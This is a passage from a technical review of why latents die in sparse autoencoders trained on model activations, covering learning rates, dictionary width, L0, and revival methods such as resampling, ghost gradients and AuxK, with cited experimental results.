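Bricken, Davies and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, since the jump on reactivation would remain. Whether the jump remains depends on the latent's history. If a latent fired regularly before it went silent, SparseAdam preserves its old $v$, so a new gradient of the usual size produces a step of at most about one learning rate. Most of that step follows the old momentum, which SparseAdam also preserves, so its direction can be badly out of date. A latent that has never fired has no stored $v$ and still gets the full step of 3.2 learning rates.

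The difference between Adam and SparseAdam should grow with the size of the dictionary. Wang and colleagues train with batches of 4,096 tokens and 50 active latents per token, or 204,800 firings per batch. With 32,768 latents, each latent fires about six times per batch on average. With a million latents, at least 80% of the dictionary gets no gradient in any given batch. Adam keeps updating those latents if they fired recently, while SparseAdam does not.

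The main evidence that the optimizer matters for sparse autoencoders comes from a million-latent dictionary in which SparseAdam and a better initialization reduced the dead fraction from 87% to below 1%. This result doesn't show whether latents die because Adam makes a large update when they fire after a long inactive period, or because momentum keeps moving them while they are inactive, since SparseAdam changes both behaviors.

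### How high the learning rate can go

Gao and colleagues varied the learning rate together with the number of latents $n$, and found that the largest rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 32,768 latents to 16 million lowers this maximum by a factor of about 23, so a rate that works well in a small dictionary can be far too high for a large one. However, the rule concerns convergence, and they did not report what fraction of latents were dead at each rate.

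"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports anecdotally, without numbers, that dead latents became fewer when the learning rate was lowered partway through a run. These runs trained dictionaries for the lowest error at a fixed compute budget, where the best learning rate is about four times higher than for training to convergence. In the paper's GPT-2 tests, the number of dead latents generally fell during training anyway, at least with AuxK or tied initialization, so it is hard to say how much the decay contributed without a parallel run at a constant rate.

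Lowering the learning rate could plausibly reduce the number of dead latents. During training, some latents die while others revive. Halving the learning rate halves the steady movement that revives latents but cuts the variance of random movement to a quarter, so accidental overshoots that kill latents should decrease more than revivals. Practitioners also report informally that a somewhat lower rate leaves fewer latents dead, in one case about 3%, with no loss in performance.

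Simon and colleagues claim that a high learning rate can kill latents even when all of them start alive. They cite their sweep on artificial activations with an offset ratio of 40, which supports the claim poorly. They write that the learning rate alone raised the dead fraction from near zero to over 90%, whether or not they had centred the data. But the figure's caption gives dead fractions below 6% at every rate for centred dictionaries, and above 84% at every rate except the highest for uncentred ones.

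If the caption is right, the highest learning rate was best for uncentred data. That would make sense with such a large offset, because a higher rate brings the shared bias to the mean sooner.

Norton's runs on GPT-2 are better evidence that high learning rates cause latents to die, because the offset is small in GPT-2 and nearly every latent should start alive. Tripling the learning rate raised the dead fraction from 0.2% to 40.7%, but made little difference after he removed the mean. This also supports Simon and colleagues' finding that centring makes the dead fraction less sensitive to the learning rate, though Norton tested only one layer and used short runs.

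Published figures rarely show how much the learning rate affects dead latents, because researchers usually tune the rate first and report results only for the one they select. Wang and colleagues tried eight rates between 0.00001 and 0.0004 for each optimizer, but give dead fractions only for the ones they chose. For their comparison across models, Simon and colleagues swept rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error, which may not have had the fewest dead latents.

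A learning rate can also be too low. When Bricken, Davies and colleagues trained their TopK network with plain gradient descent, lower rates left more neurons dead. These neurons had not moved close enough to the data by the time $k$ reached its target, and after that they never ranked among the $k$ most active. A sparse autoencoder whose $k$ shrinks during training could fail in the same way.

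## Why wider dictionaries have more dead latents

Widening a dictionary while L0 stays the same usually raises its dead fraction. There are four plausible explanations, and each predicts something different:

- The language model has too few concepts to fill the dictionary. If so, longer training won't help, and an even wider dictionary will have no more alive latents.
- The concepts exist, but those still without a latent are so rare that training provides too few examples of them. More data, or more text about a rare topic, should then produce more alive latents.
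- More latents compete for the same number of places on each token. Raising L0 should then help, even with the same data.
- Settings tuned on narrow dictionaries, such as the learning rate and the starting weights, work badly in wide ones. Retuning them should then help at the same width, L0 and amount of data.

Several of these can be true at once, and most published comparisons change more than one of the conditions.

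### How common a concept must be to get a latent

Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts had their own latent in each of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had a one-word name with few other common meanings. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead, because their names have other meanings.

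To look for a concept's latent, they gave Sonnet a prompt that mentioned the concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then explained what each one responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

Common concepts almost always had a latent, and very rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept's chance of having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents. That is a little less than once per million tokens in the smallest dictionary, once per 2.7 million in the middle one and once per 12 million in the largest. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion alive latents to have a 50% chance of including a latent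 for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Zipf's law may be the reason, though Templeton and colleagues mention it only as speculation. Suppose the concept ranked $r$ by frequency appears on a fraction $c/r$ of tokens, and that latents learn concepts in order of frequency. A dictionary with $n$ alive latents then covers the $n$ most common concepts, and the rarest of these appears on a fraction $c/n$ of tokens. The threshold therefore falls in proportion to $1/n$, as it did in the Sonnet dictionaries.

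The rule depends on the number of alive latents, so we can use it to estimate how much dead ones reduce coverage. If all 33.5 million latents in the largest dictionary had been alive, it should have covered concepts almost three times rarer than it did. But the rule doesn't explain why some latents died, because anything that stops a dictionary from learning rare concepts will both reduce the number of alive latents and raise the threshold.

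### Why the data may have to grow with the dictionary

Suppose a latent needs to see $m$ examples of a concept to learn it. In $T$ training tokens, a concept with frequency $p$ appears $pT$ times, so the rarest concept that can be learned has $p = m/T$. Under Zipf's law, the number of concepts at least this common is $c/p$, which gives

$$n = \frac{cT}{m}, \qquad T = \frac{m}{c}\,n$$

Learning twice as many latents then takes twice as many tokens. Templeton and colleagues reach the same conclusion by assuming that each latent needs a fixed number of examples.

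The number of training tokens needed, $T$, grows faster with the number of latents learned, $n$, if rare concepts are rarer than Zipf's law predicts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) assume that frequency falls with rank $r$ as $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The same argument then gives $T \propto n^{1+\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a value they use in a simulation, learning twice as many latents takes 2.8 times as many tokens.

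A ReLU latent dies when training lowers its activation on tokens where firing doesn't help, until it stops firing altogether. To avoid this, it has to align with a useful concept first. That is less likely in a wide dictionary, because the concepts that other latents don't already represent are rarer. The shortage of examples doesn't kill the latent directly, because a latent that got no gradient would keep its starting weights and, with zero biases and centred activations, would go on firing on about half of all tokens.

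A rough calculation with the default settings of Anthropic's April 2024 recipe shows how much this could matter. At a learning rate of 0.00005, Adam lowers a latent's bias by about that much per step. Encoder vectors start with a length of about 0.1, so for isotropic activations a latent's highest pre-activation over 10 million tokens is about 0.52. If only the bias moved, silencing the latent would take about 10,000 steps, or 43 million tokens. In that period, a concept that occurs once per 131,072 tokens, about the rarest that a dictionary of 131,072 latents should cover, would appear about 325 times, while one that occurs once per 12 million tokens would appear three or four times.

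Gao and colleagues measured how many training tokens dictionaries of different widths need before their reconstruction error stops improving. The number of tokens grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4 and $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small, where $n$ is the number of latents. On GPT-4, a dictionary 32 times wider therefore needs about 9.5 times as many tokens, or about 30% as many per latent. The fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the researchers tried only a few widely spaced learning rates.

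This growth is slower than the proportional growth derived above, possibly because rare concepts contribute little to the average error, so the error can level off while latents for rare concepts are still learning. Gao and colleagues also expect the trend to stop holding at some width, because otherwise the number of tokens on which each latent gets a gradient would shrink towards zero.

OpenAI lacked the resources to train its 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 to convergence. The dictionary was trained on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,400 per latent, yet only 7% of its latents were dead. A dictionary can therefore be undertrained without having many dead latents, at least with tied initialization and AuxK. OpenAI's later dictionary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is narrower, with 2.1 million latents, and was trained on 136 billion tokens of GPT-4o activations,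 or about 65,000 per latent. The paper's list of training settings doesn't include the fraction of dead latents, so it doesn't show whether 27 times as much data per latent makes a difference.

### Whether the concepts have run out

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found in their largest dictionary latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. About 22 million of that dictionary's latents were dead, so it had more than enough unused latents to represent the dozen or so missing boroughs.

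The search could have missed some boroughs because it covered only the five most active latents on one token and relied on explanations written by a language model. Sonnet may also represent a borough at this layer as a combination of broader concepts. Templeton and colleagues suggest, for example, that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City. A missing latent therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary missed a separate direction in the activations.

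The counts of alive latents are stronger evidence that the dead latents in the middle-sized Sonnet dictionary had more to learn. That dictionary had 2.7 million alive latents and 1.5 million dead ones. The largest dictionary had 9 million more alive latents, so Sonnet's middle layer had enough concepts for more than 2.7 million. Some of the extra latents divide up concepts that a smaller dictionary already covers. For example, one San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Others are new, such as a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

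Anthropic tested the effect of frequency more directly in September 2024. The largest Sonnet dictionary had few latents specific to biological weapons, so the team added synthetic text on the subject to the dictionary's training data. Before, the most relevant latents covered dangerous or illegal items in general, including bombs and drugs. Afterwards, the most important latent for recognising harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another responded to the spread of viral particles. Sonnet hadn't changed, so it must already have represented these distinctions. Anthropic didn't report how many latents were dead before and after, so it's unclear whether the new latents would otherwise have died or learned something else.

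Templeton and colleagues think they have probably found orders of magnitude fewer concepts than Sonnet contains. Anthropic also attributed the ultralow density cluster to training rather than to a shortage of concepts.

It is more plausible that a dictionary runs out of things to learn when its training data are narrow. *ELROND* (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on 50,000 gradient vectors from an image-generating diffusion model, all for the single concept "monster". With $k$ fixed at 32, widening the dictionary from 2,048 to 65,536 latents reduced the share ever used from 73% to 14%. The number of used latents rose from 1,497 to 9,228, roughly in proportion to the width raised to the power 0.52. The exponent for the Sonnet dictionaries was 0.70. The widest *ELROND* dictionary had more latents than there were training examples.

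Even there, a shortage of features to learn can't explain the unused latents in the narrower dictionaries. The smallest dictionary left 551 latents unused, but one twice as wide used 731 more latents than the smallest did. The experiment also kept the data and $k$ the same at every width, so wider dictionaries had fewer examples per latent and more competition between latents. The paper chose the smallest size as the most efficient.

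Michaud and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think surplus latents could still be useful. They model the best possible autoencoder as dividing its latents among concepts. If each concept is a single direction, it needs only one latent, and a dictionary of $N$ latents should cover the $N$ most common concepts. But some concepts may be continuous, like positions around a circle, and several latents can then each cover part of the range. When they trained ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, the loss kept falling until dozens of latents each covered a small arc.

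This could leave rare concepts uncovered in a very wide dictionary. Suppose the loss on a continuous concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents share it. If every concept behaves this way and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

so a shrinking share of the dictionary goes to new concepts. In one simulation, a single continuous concept took so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million covered only 3 million concepts. The missing boroughs could have a similar cause, with alive latents crowded onto common concepts.

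In this model, however, every latent lowers the loss, so crowding can't explain why 65% of latents never fire. Surplus latents would be useless only if no discrete concepts remained and adding more latents to continuous concepts stopped helping. The second condition can happen, because the loss levelled off after only a few latents when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues don't know which geometry is typical of real networks.

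### Competition for a fixed number of places

At a fixed L0, widening the dictionary reduces each latent's average share of both the places and the gradients.

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) varied $k$ and width together on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather-forecasting network. GraphCast represents the globe as 40,962 points, each with an activation vector of 512 numbers. Running it on 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals gave 2.39 billion vectors from the middle layer. The researchers trained TopK dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents with $k$ between 16 and 256, all with AuxK. They counted a latent as dead if it hadn't fired on the last 5 million vectors.

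The sparser dictionaries took much longer to lose their dead latents, especially when they were wide. For a given width, the amount of data needed for 90% of latents to be alive followed roughly a power law in $k$. Some of the sparsest dictionaries never reached 90%.

A lack of data is unlikely to be the reason. With 16,384 latents and $k = 16$, each latent fires an average of 2.3 million times in a full pass through the dataset. Neighbouring points on the globe have similar weather, so there are fewer independent examples than firings, but still many. GraphCast has only 36.7 million parameters, so it may have fewer concepts than a large language model. But with the same network and data, dictionaries of the same width filled up sooner when $k$ was larger.

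The effect of width is less certain than the effect of $k$, because MacMillan and Ouellette used the same learning rate for every dictionary. If the highest workable rate falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, it is 2.8 times lower at 16,384 latents than at 2,048, so the shared rate may have been too high for the widest dictionaries.

Language models show an even larger effect of L0. In the Llama-3.1-8B runs by Wang and colleagues, most latents in the widest residual-stream dictionary at layer 15 were dead at an L0 of 32, and almost all were alive at 128. The language model, width and number of training tokens didn't change, so neither a lack of concepts nor a lack of text can explain why most latents were dead at the lower L0. Cosine scoring, which changes how latents compete at a given width and L0, also left far fewer dead at some layers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw more dead latents at a low L0 too,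 on artificial data with more features than the dictionary had latents.

However, raising L0 both lets more latents fire on each token and gives the average latent more gradients. Longer training at a fixed L0 only adds gradients. In the weather study, longer training reduced the number of dead latents, but the sparsest dictionaries still had many at the end. This suggests that competition among latents itself contributes to dead latents when L0 is very low.

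The Sonnet dictionaries use ReLU with an L1 penalty, so their latents compete to reduce the remaining reconstruction error rather than for a fixed number of active slots per token. L0, the average number of latents active per token, stayed below 300 at every width, so each latent's average share of the firings still fell as the width grew.

### Anthropic's two reports

In April, Anthropic reported that its training recipe left less than 1% of latents dead. A month later, Templeton and colleagues trained the Sonnet dictionaries with essentially the same recipe, but 35% and 65% of latents were dead in the two larger ones. The table compares the April report's small-model runs with the Sonnet runs.

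| | April 2024 runs | Claude 3 Sonnet runs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | one or four layers | size not disclosed |
| Activations | feed-forward layers and residual stream | residual stream, middle layer |
| Latents | 131,072 | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million |
| L1 coefficient | 2, 5 or 10 | 5 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | not disclosed |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 by default, adjusted by scaling laws | value not disclosed, chosen with scaling laws and a narrow sweep |

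The difference in language model probably matters less than it seems. If dictionaries ran out of concepts, this should happen first on small models, which presumably represent fewer concepts. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error at a fixed $k$. They also used two parts of Anthropic's recipe for their ReLU dictionaries on GPT-4, increasing the L1 penalty gradually and weighting it by decoder length. They report that their ReLU dictionaries generally had few dead latents, but give no number for GPT-4. The three Sonnet dictionaries share a model and a layer, so neither the model nor the layer can explain the rise in dead latents from 2% to 65%.

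Training length is a more likely explanation. The small-model runs used batches of 4,096 tokens, so each run trained on 819 million tokens, or 6,250 per latent. The next table shows how many tokens wider dictionaries would need if the requirement grew from this level as $n^{0.65}$ or in proportion to $n$.

| Latents | Tokens if growth is $n^{0.65}$ | Tokens if growth is proportional |
|---|---|---|
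| 131,072 | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 3.2 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 4,194,304 | 7.8 billion | 26 billion |
| 33,554,432 | 30 billion | 210 billion |

The figures in the middle column are probably too low for a large language model. By the same formula, 16 million latents would need 19 billion tokens, but Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary of that size hadn't converged after 40 billion. With the default 200,000 steps and the same batch size, the largest Sonnet dictionary would have had only 24 tokens per latent. Templeton and colleagues adjusted the number of steps for that run but don't report the new number.

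Their method chose the number of steps that minimized the loss at a fixed compute budget. As the budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so each latent got less training in larger runs. If, for illustration, width grew as compute to the power 0.55 and steps as compute to the power 0.45, a hundredfold larger budget would give 12.6 times as many latents but 37% fewer tokens per latent.

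This method can allow many dead latents, since the loss can fall while the dead fraction rises. Templeton and colleagues say that dictionaries with low loss tend to have fewer dead latents, but this may be true only when comparing dictionaries of the same width.

The learning rate is harder to judge. Templeton and colleagues found that the learning rate with the lowest loss fell as the compute budget grew, and they extended this trend to set the rates for the larger runs. However, the rate with the lowest loss may not be the one that leaves the fewest latents dead. Under the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule, the highest workable rate at 34 million latents is 16 times lower than at 131,072. Without the actual values, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the Sonnet rates fell that far.

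The starting weights may also have worked less well for wider dictionaries, because the April recipe's initial reconstruction error grows with width. Anthropic addressed this problem in its January 2025 recipe.

Anthropic could help narrow down the cause by publishing the number of steps and the learning rate for each Sonnet dictionary. If all three had about the same number of tokens per latent, a shortage of data would be a poor explanation for the rise in dead latents, unless learning rare concepts requires the number of tokens to grow faster than the number of latents. If the largest dictionary had far fewer tokens per latent, the next step would be to train the 4-million dictionary several times longer at the same learning rate. The longer run would have to start from scratch, with the L1 penalty rising over a proportionally longer period, because the encoder has no shared bias that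 could revive permanently silent latents.

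## Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK as tests of the causes

Methods for reviving dead latents can also be used to study why they are dead. Researchers give dead latents new weights or an extra gradient, keep the data and dictionary width the same, and count how many are alive at the end. If a latent comes back because it gets a gradient again, the missing gradient was keeping it dead, but that doesn't show what killed it in the first place. We can learn more from a failed revival. If a latent gets new weights and dies again, whatever killed it is probably still present.

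### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues introduced resampling in 2023. They ran it four times, at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000:

1. Find the latents that haven't fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Measure the loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale the input to length one and make it the latent's decoder direction.
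5. Give the encoder the same direction, at a fifth of the average encoder length of living latents, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for all the changed weights.

A resampled latent starts as a copy of an input that the dictionary reconstructs badly. It fires only weakly on similar inputs, so it hardly disturbs the other latents. Resampling also simultaneously corrects a mismatched decoder, a bias that has drifted down and stale optimizer averages, so we can't tell from a successful revival which of these had been the problem. Bricken and colleagues did find that resampling worked better than giving dead latents ordinary random weights, which suggests that a useful direction matters as well as a working gradient.

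Gao and colleagues resampled dead latents in their ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 small four times per run, every 12,500 or 25,000 steps. If the first interval began at the start of training, the last resampling came no later than step 100,000 of about 390,000. Few latents were dead at the end, so most resampled latents apparently stayed alive without further resampling. On GPT-4, they gradually increased the L1 penalty instead of resampling. If few latents died there too, raising the penalty gradually may prevent many of the deaths that resampling repairs, although the two sets of runs also differed in other ways.

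Resampling worked less well in very wide dictionaries. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that more than half of the latents in its largest autoencoders could be dead even with resampling. Some may have died for the first time after the last resampling. The rest died again after resampling had given them new weights, a matching decoder and a working gradient.

### Ghost gradients

The same January bulletin proposed ghost gradients as a replacement. They leave a dead latent's weights in place and add a term to the loss that gives it a gradient:

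1. Compute the reconstruction and its error $e$ as usual.
2. Run the autoencoder again with only the dead latents, meaning those that haven't fired for 2 million tokens, and replace their ReLU with an exponential.
3. Scale the output of this second pass to half the length of $e$.
4. Compute the squared error between this output and $e$.
5. Scale that error to the same size as the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total loss.

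Both scale factors count as constants when computing gradients. Write $s$ for the factor in step 3 and $g = s\sum_i \exp(p_i)\,d_i$ for the scaled output of the dead latents. Apart from the constant in step 5, the gradient on a dead latent's pre-activation is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_i}\lVert e - g\rVert^2 = -2\,s\,\exp(p_i)\,(e-g)\cdot d_i$$

The factor $\exp(p_i)$ is positive for any pre-activation $p_i$. For a latent with pre-activations between −3 and −0.5, the factor ranges from 0.05 to 0.61, so the latent gets a gradient on every token, and the gradient tends to be larger where the latent is closer to firing.

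Anthropic reasons that the output is shorter than the error it should match, so training tends to lengthen it by raising the pre-activations. This works only if the output points roughly towards the error. With a single dead latent and a decoder vector of length one, $(e-g)\cdot d_i$ is positive only when the decoder direction is within 60 degrees of the error. On other tokens, the ghost gradient pushes the pre-activation further down. The ghost gradient also turns the decoder towards the error, so a latent can first learn a useful direction and then start to fire on the tokens that match it. Anthropic's later loss on inactive latents does not need this alignment to raise the pre-activations.

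In the first results, ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none, and the dictionaries performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of living latents. The method roughly doubled the compute for training, but Anthropic argued that this often took less compute than training a larger dictionary in which half the latents died.

A month later, Anthropic was less confident in ghost gradients, which were a big improvement for one-layer language models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. The team had also found a bug that marked every latent as dead for the first steps of training, so all of them received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, even though this loss didn't include the ghost term.

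The bug gave ghost gradients to latents that weren't dead, so part of the method's benefit must have come from helping living latents early in training. This may be because at the start, when the error is nearly the whole input, ghost gradients turn decoder directions towards real activations and raise the pre-activations that match them. Anthropic didn't offer this explanation, and it reported the bug's effect on the loss but not on the number of dead latents.

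In March, Anthropic wrote that several of its earlier methods no longer brought meaningful improvements, because other changes, including bug fixes, had improved training. In notices on its January and February bulletins in the Transformer Circuits Thread, it identified three methods on which it had changed its view: ghost gradients, a setting for Adam's $\beta_1$, and pruning. It didn't mention resampling there. Anthropic said that ghost gradients no longer helped once the rest of the training had improved, not that they had failed to revive latents. By April, the recipe published in the Thread used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. This suggests that avoidable faults in training caused many of the earlier deaths. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained with essentially the same recipe, so presumably also without a revival method, and it is unknown how many of their dead latents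 such a method would have saved.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to replicate the January result and found that ghost gradients did worse than resampling. They became competitive when the team multiplied the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that were dead. In the original version, step 5 makes the ghost loss as large as the whole reconstruction loss even if only one latent is dead. A latent that has just revived would then have a large running average of squared gradients, so Adam would take very small steps when the ordinary gradients returned. That could explain why scaling down the ghost loss helped. The team still kept resampling as its default.

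The team also tried setting $\beta_1$ to zero, which sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. This is a weak test of whether momentum kills latents, because without momentum the same total movement happens in one larger step.

### AuxK

AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced in June 2024, keeps the idea of training dead latents on the leftover error but drops the exponential and most of the rescaling. During training, it flags a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. For each token, it then takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ flagged latents with the highest pre-activations and uses them to reconstruct the error:

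$$\hat e = \sum_{i \in D_{\text{aux}}(x)} z_i\, d_i, \qquad L_{\text{total}} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat e\rVert^2$$

Here $D_{\text{aux}}(x)$ is the set of selected dead latents. Usually $\alpha$ is 1/32 and $k_{\text{aux}}$ is a power of two close to half the number of input dimensions, such as 512 for GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues found that training was not very sensitive to either setting. They normalize the auxiliary error separately for each token because the error's size changes during training, and they set the loss to zero in the rare cases when it is numerically undefined.

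| | Resampling | Ghost gradients | AuxK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence before a latent counts as dead | 12,500 steps | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
| What the latent gets | new weights | a gradient at any pre-activation | a gradient when it ranks high enough among dead latents |
| Direct help if its pre-activations are always negative | yes | yes | no |
| Extra compute | very little | about 100% | about 10% |

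AuxK adds little computation because it reuses the pre-activations the encoder has already computed. It also removes competition with living latents. Suppose 90% of a dictionary of 2 million latents are dead, with $k = 32$ and $k_{\text{aux}} = 512$. If selection were even, each dead latent would get an auxiliary gradient on about one token in 3,500, while each living latent would fire on about one in 6,250. The dead latents would get gradients more often than the living ones, though with a smaller weight in the loss.

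To count as alive, a revived latent must still outrank living latents to enter the top $k$. AuxK therefore tests whether a latent can do so after some training without that competition. It is a poor test for latents that are negative on every token, so it can't undo the initial damage from a large offset.

In OpenAI's ablation on GPT-2, the number of dead latents generally fell during training with AuxK alone, with tied initialization alone and with both. AuxK, which gives dead latents a gradient, and tied initialization, which starts latents in a better direction, each seem to help.

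### A test on medical text embeddings

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, compared TopK dictionaries trained with and without an auxiliary loss. They wanted to use interpretable latents to search a collection of about 245,000 medical passages, so they trained the dictionaries on embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole passage or query. They counted a latent as dead only if it fired on none of the training passages or queries, which avoids miscounting rare latents as dead because the sample is too short. The table orders the dictionaries by average firing rate, which is $k$ divided by the number of latents. The dead counts are averages over three runs.

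| Embedding model | Latents | k | Average firing rate | Dead without auxiliary loss | Dead with auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9,216 | 64 | 0.7% | 2,713 (29.4%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 128 | 1.4% | 1,296 (14.1%) | 184 (2.0%) |
| BGE | 3,072 | 64 | 2.1% | 167 (5.4%) | not reported |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 256 | 2.8% | 374 (4.1%) | not reported |
| BGE | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% | 36 (1.2%) | not reported |
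| BGE | 3,072 | 256 | 8.3% | 30 (1.0%) | not reported |

At a $k$ of 64, the auxiliary loss removed nearly 99% of the dead latents on the Gemini embeddings. It left about 38, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 116, but the drop is far larger than that uncertainty. A missing gradient was clearly keeping these latents dead. An auxiliary loss of this kind gives no direct gradient to latents that are negative on every text, so most of the revived latents had probably been positive on some texts but never in the top 64.

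Bouchacourt and Brison started the shared bias at the geometric median of the data and tied the encoder to the decoder at initialization, so neither a large offset nor mismatched starting directions is a likely cause of the dead latents. Without the auxiliary loss, the dead fraction falls steadily as the average firing rate rises, and the two embedding models follow the same trend. This suggests that latents die at a low $k$ because each gets a small share of the places among the top $k$, and so of the gradients. The learning rate was the same in every run, so it may have contributed too.

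In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robot-control models, at most 11 of the 4,096 latents in each dictionary (0.27%) were dead. Turning off the auxiliary loss changed neither the dead fraction nor the reconstruction error, which shows only that these dictionaries didn't need the loss.

### Where an auxiliary loss falls short

AuxK failed to keep all latents alive in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka dictionaries trained on SynthSAEBench's artificial data at an L0 of 15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to 384 and scaled the auxiliary loss down proportionally when fewer than 384 latents were dead.

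One possible reason is that many of these latents still fired occasionally. After a single firing, a latent no longer counts as dead, so it gets no auxiliary gradient until it has gone another full window without firing. If it isn't yet useful enough to be selected regularly, it can spend most of its time with almost no gradient from either loss. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

In the Matryoshka dictionaries, the auxiliary loss also had the wrong target. The first 128 latents must reconstruct the input on their own, and they leave a large error. Standard AuxK trains a dead latent from this group on the much smaller error left by all 4,096 latents, so it may learn a detail of little use to the first 128. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each group its own auxiliary loss, based on the error at that group's level. This left fewer dead latents and produced better dictionaries,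 especially at a low L0, but some latents still died. Since standard AuxK had also given dead latents a gradient, the direction of the gradient must matter too.

A low L0 doesn't always kill latents, though. In the same benchmark, ordinary ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty had no problem with dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss, as long as the penalty increased gradually at the start of training.

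Auxiliary losses can also fail on language models. More than 90% of latents were dead in Naihin and Stambler's per-token TopK dictionary on Qwen3-8B, despite AuxK. Such failures are evidence that a missing gradient is not the only cause of dead latents.

### Whether revived latents are useful

AuxK can keep a latent alive without making it useful. Gao and colleagues note that a latent firing less than about once in 10 million tokens is marked dead again and gets auxiliary gradients again, which sets a rough minimum firing rate. A useless latent could therefore repeatedly die and revive and still count as alive at the end of training.

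In their GPT-2 dictionaries, however, the firing rates formed a single smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, with no separate group of latents that fire very rarely, like the ultralow density cluster that Bricken and colleagues found. If AuxK had filled the dictionary with latents that barely fire, a second hump should have appeared near the minimum rate. Its absence is mildly reassuring, but a latent can fire at a normal rate and still be useless.

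In the medical search experiments, about 2,700 more latents were alive with the auxiliary loss at a $k$ of 64, but search quality did not improve on any of the six datasets. Bouchacourt and Brison made ten comparisons across the two values of $k$ on the five datasets that the dictionaries hadn't trained on. Quality was lower in three and about the same in seven. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1 on a 100-point scale. These dictionaries may have had more latents than they needed, since making them wider didn't improve search at these values of $k$ either. Wang and colleagues likewise found that, at one layer of Llama attention outputs, AuxK left far fewer dead latents than their initialization method did but gave worse reconstruction.

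Artificial data allow a more direct check because the true features are known. In SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit dictionaries never had a dead latent and reconstructed the data better than any other type, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the data even better but recovered the features less well. The overlap let the latents lower the error without matching the true features. Nothing had revived these latents, so the result doesn't measure the quality of latents revived by AuxK, but it does show that a dictionary with no dead latents can still fail to learn the true features.

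A low dead count and good recovery can also go together. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, tested a model called BeFOND on the same kind of data, with 4,096 latents. It had no dead latents and recovered the true features better than the other methods at every level of overlap. BeFOND works out each latent's activation separately for every input, instead of using an encoder that can get stuck. Each activation is a probability that is never exactly zero, so no latent loses its gradient completely. BeFOND also enlarges the updates for rarely active latents, which would otherwise learn slowly.

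In BeFOND, latents with overlapping directions can suppress or excite one another. When Vafaii and colleagues ran an ablation that kept only the excitation, nearly the whole dictionary became active, but it recovered the true features less well than when they kept the suppression. Some competition therefore helps latents learn distinct features, though too much can leave some latents without a gradient.
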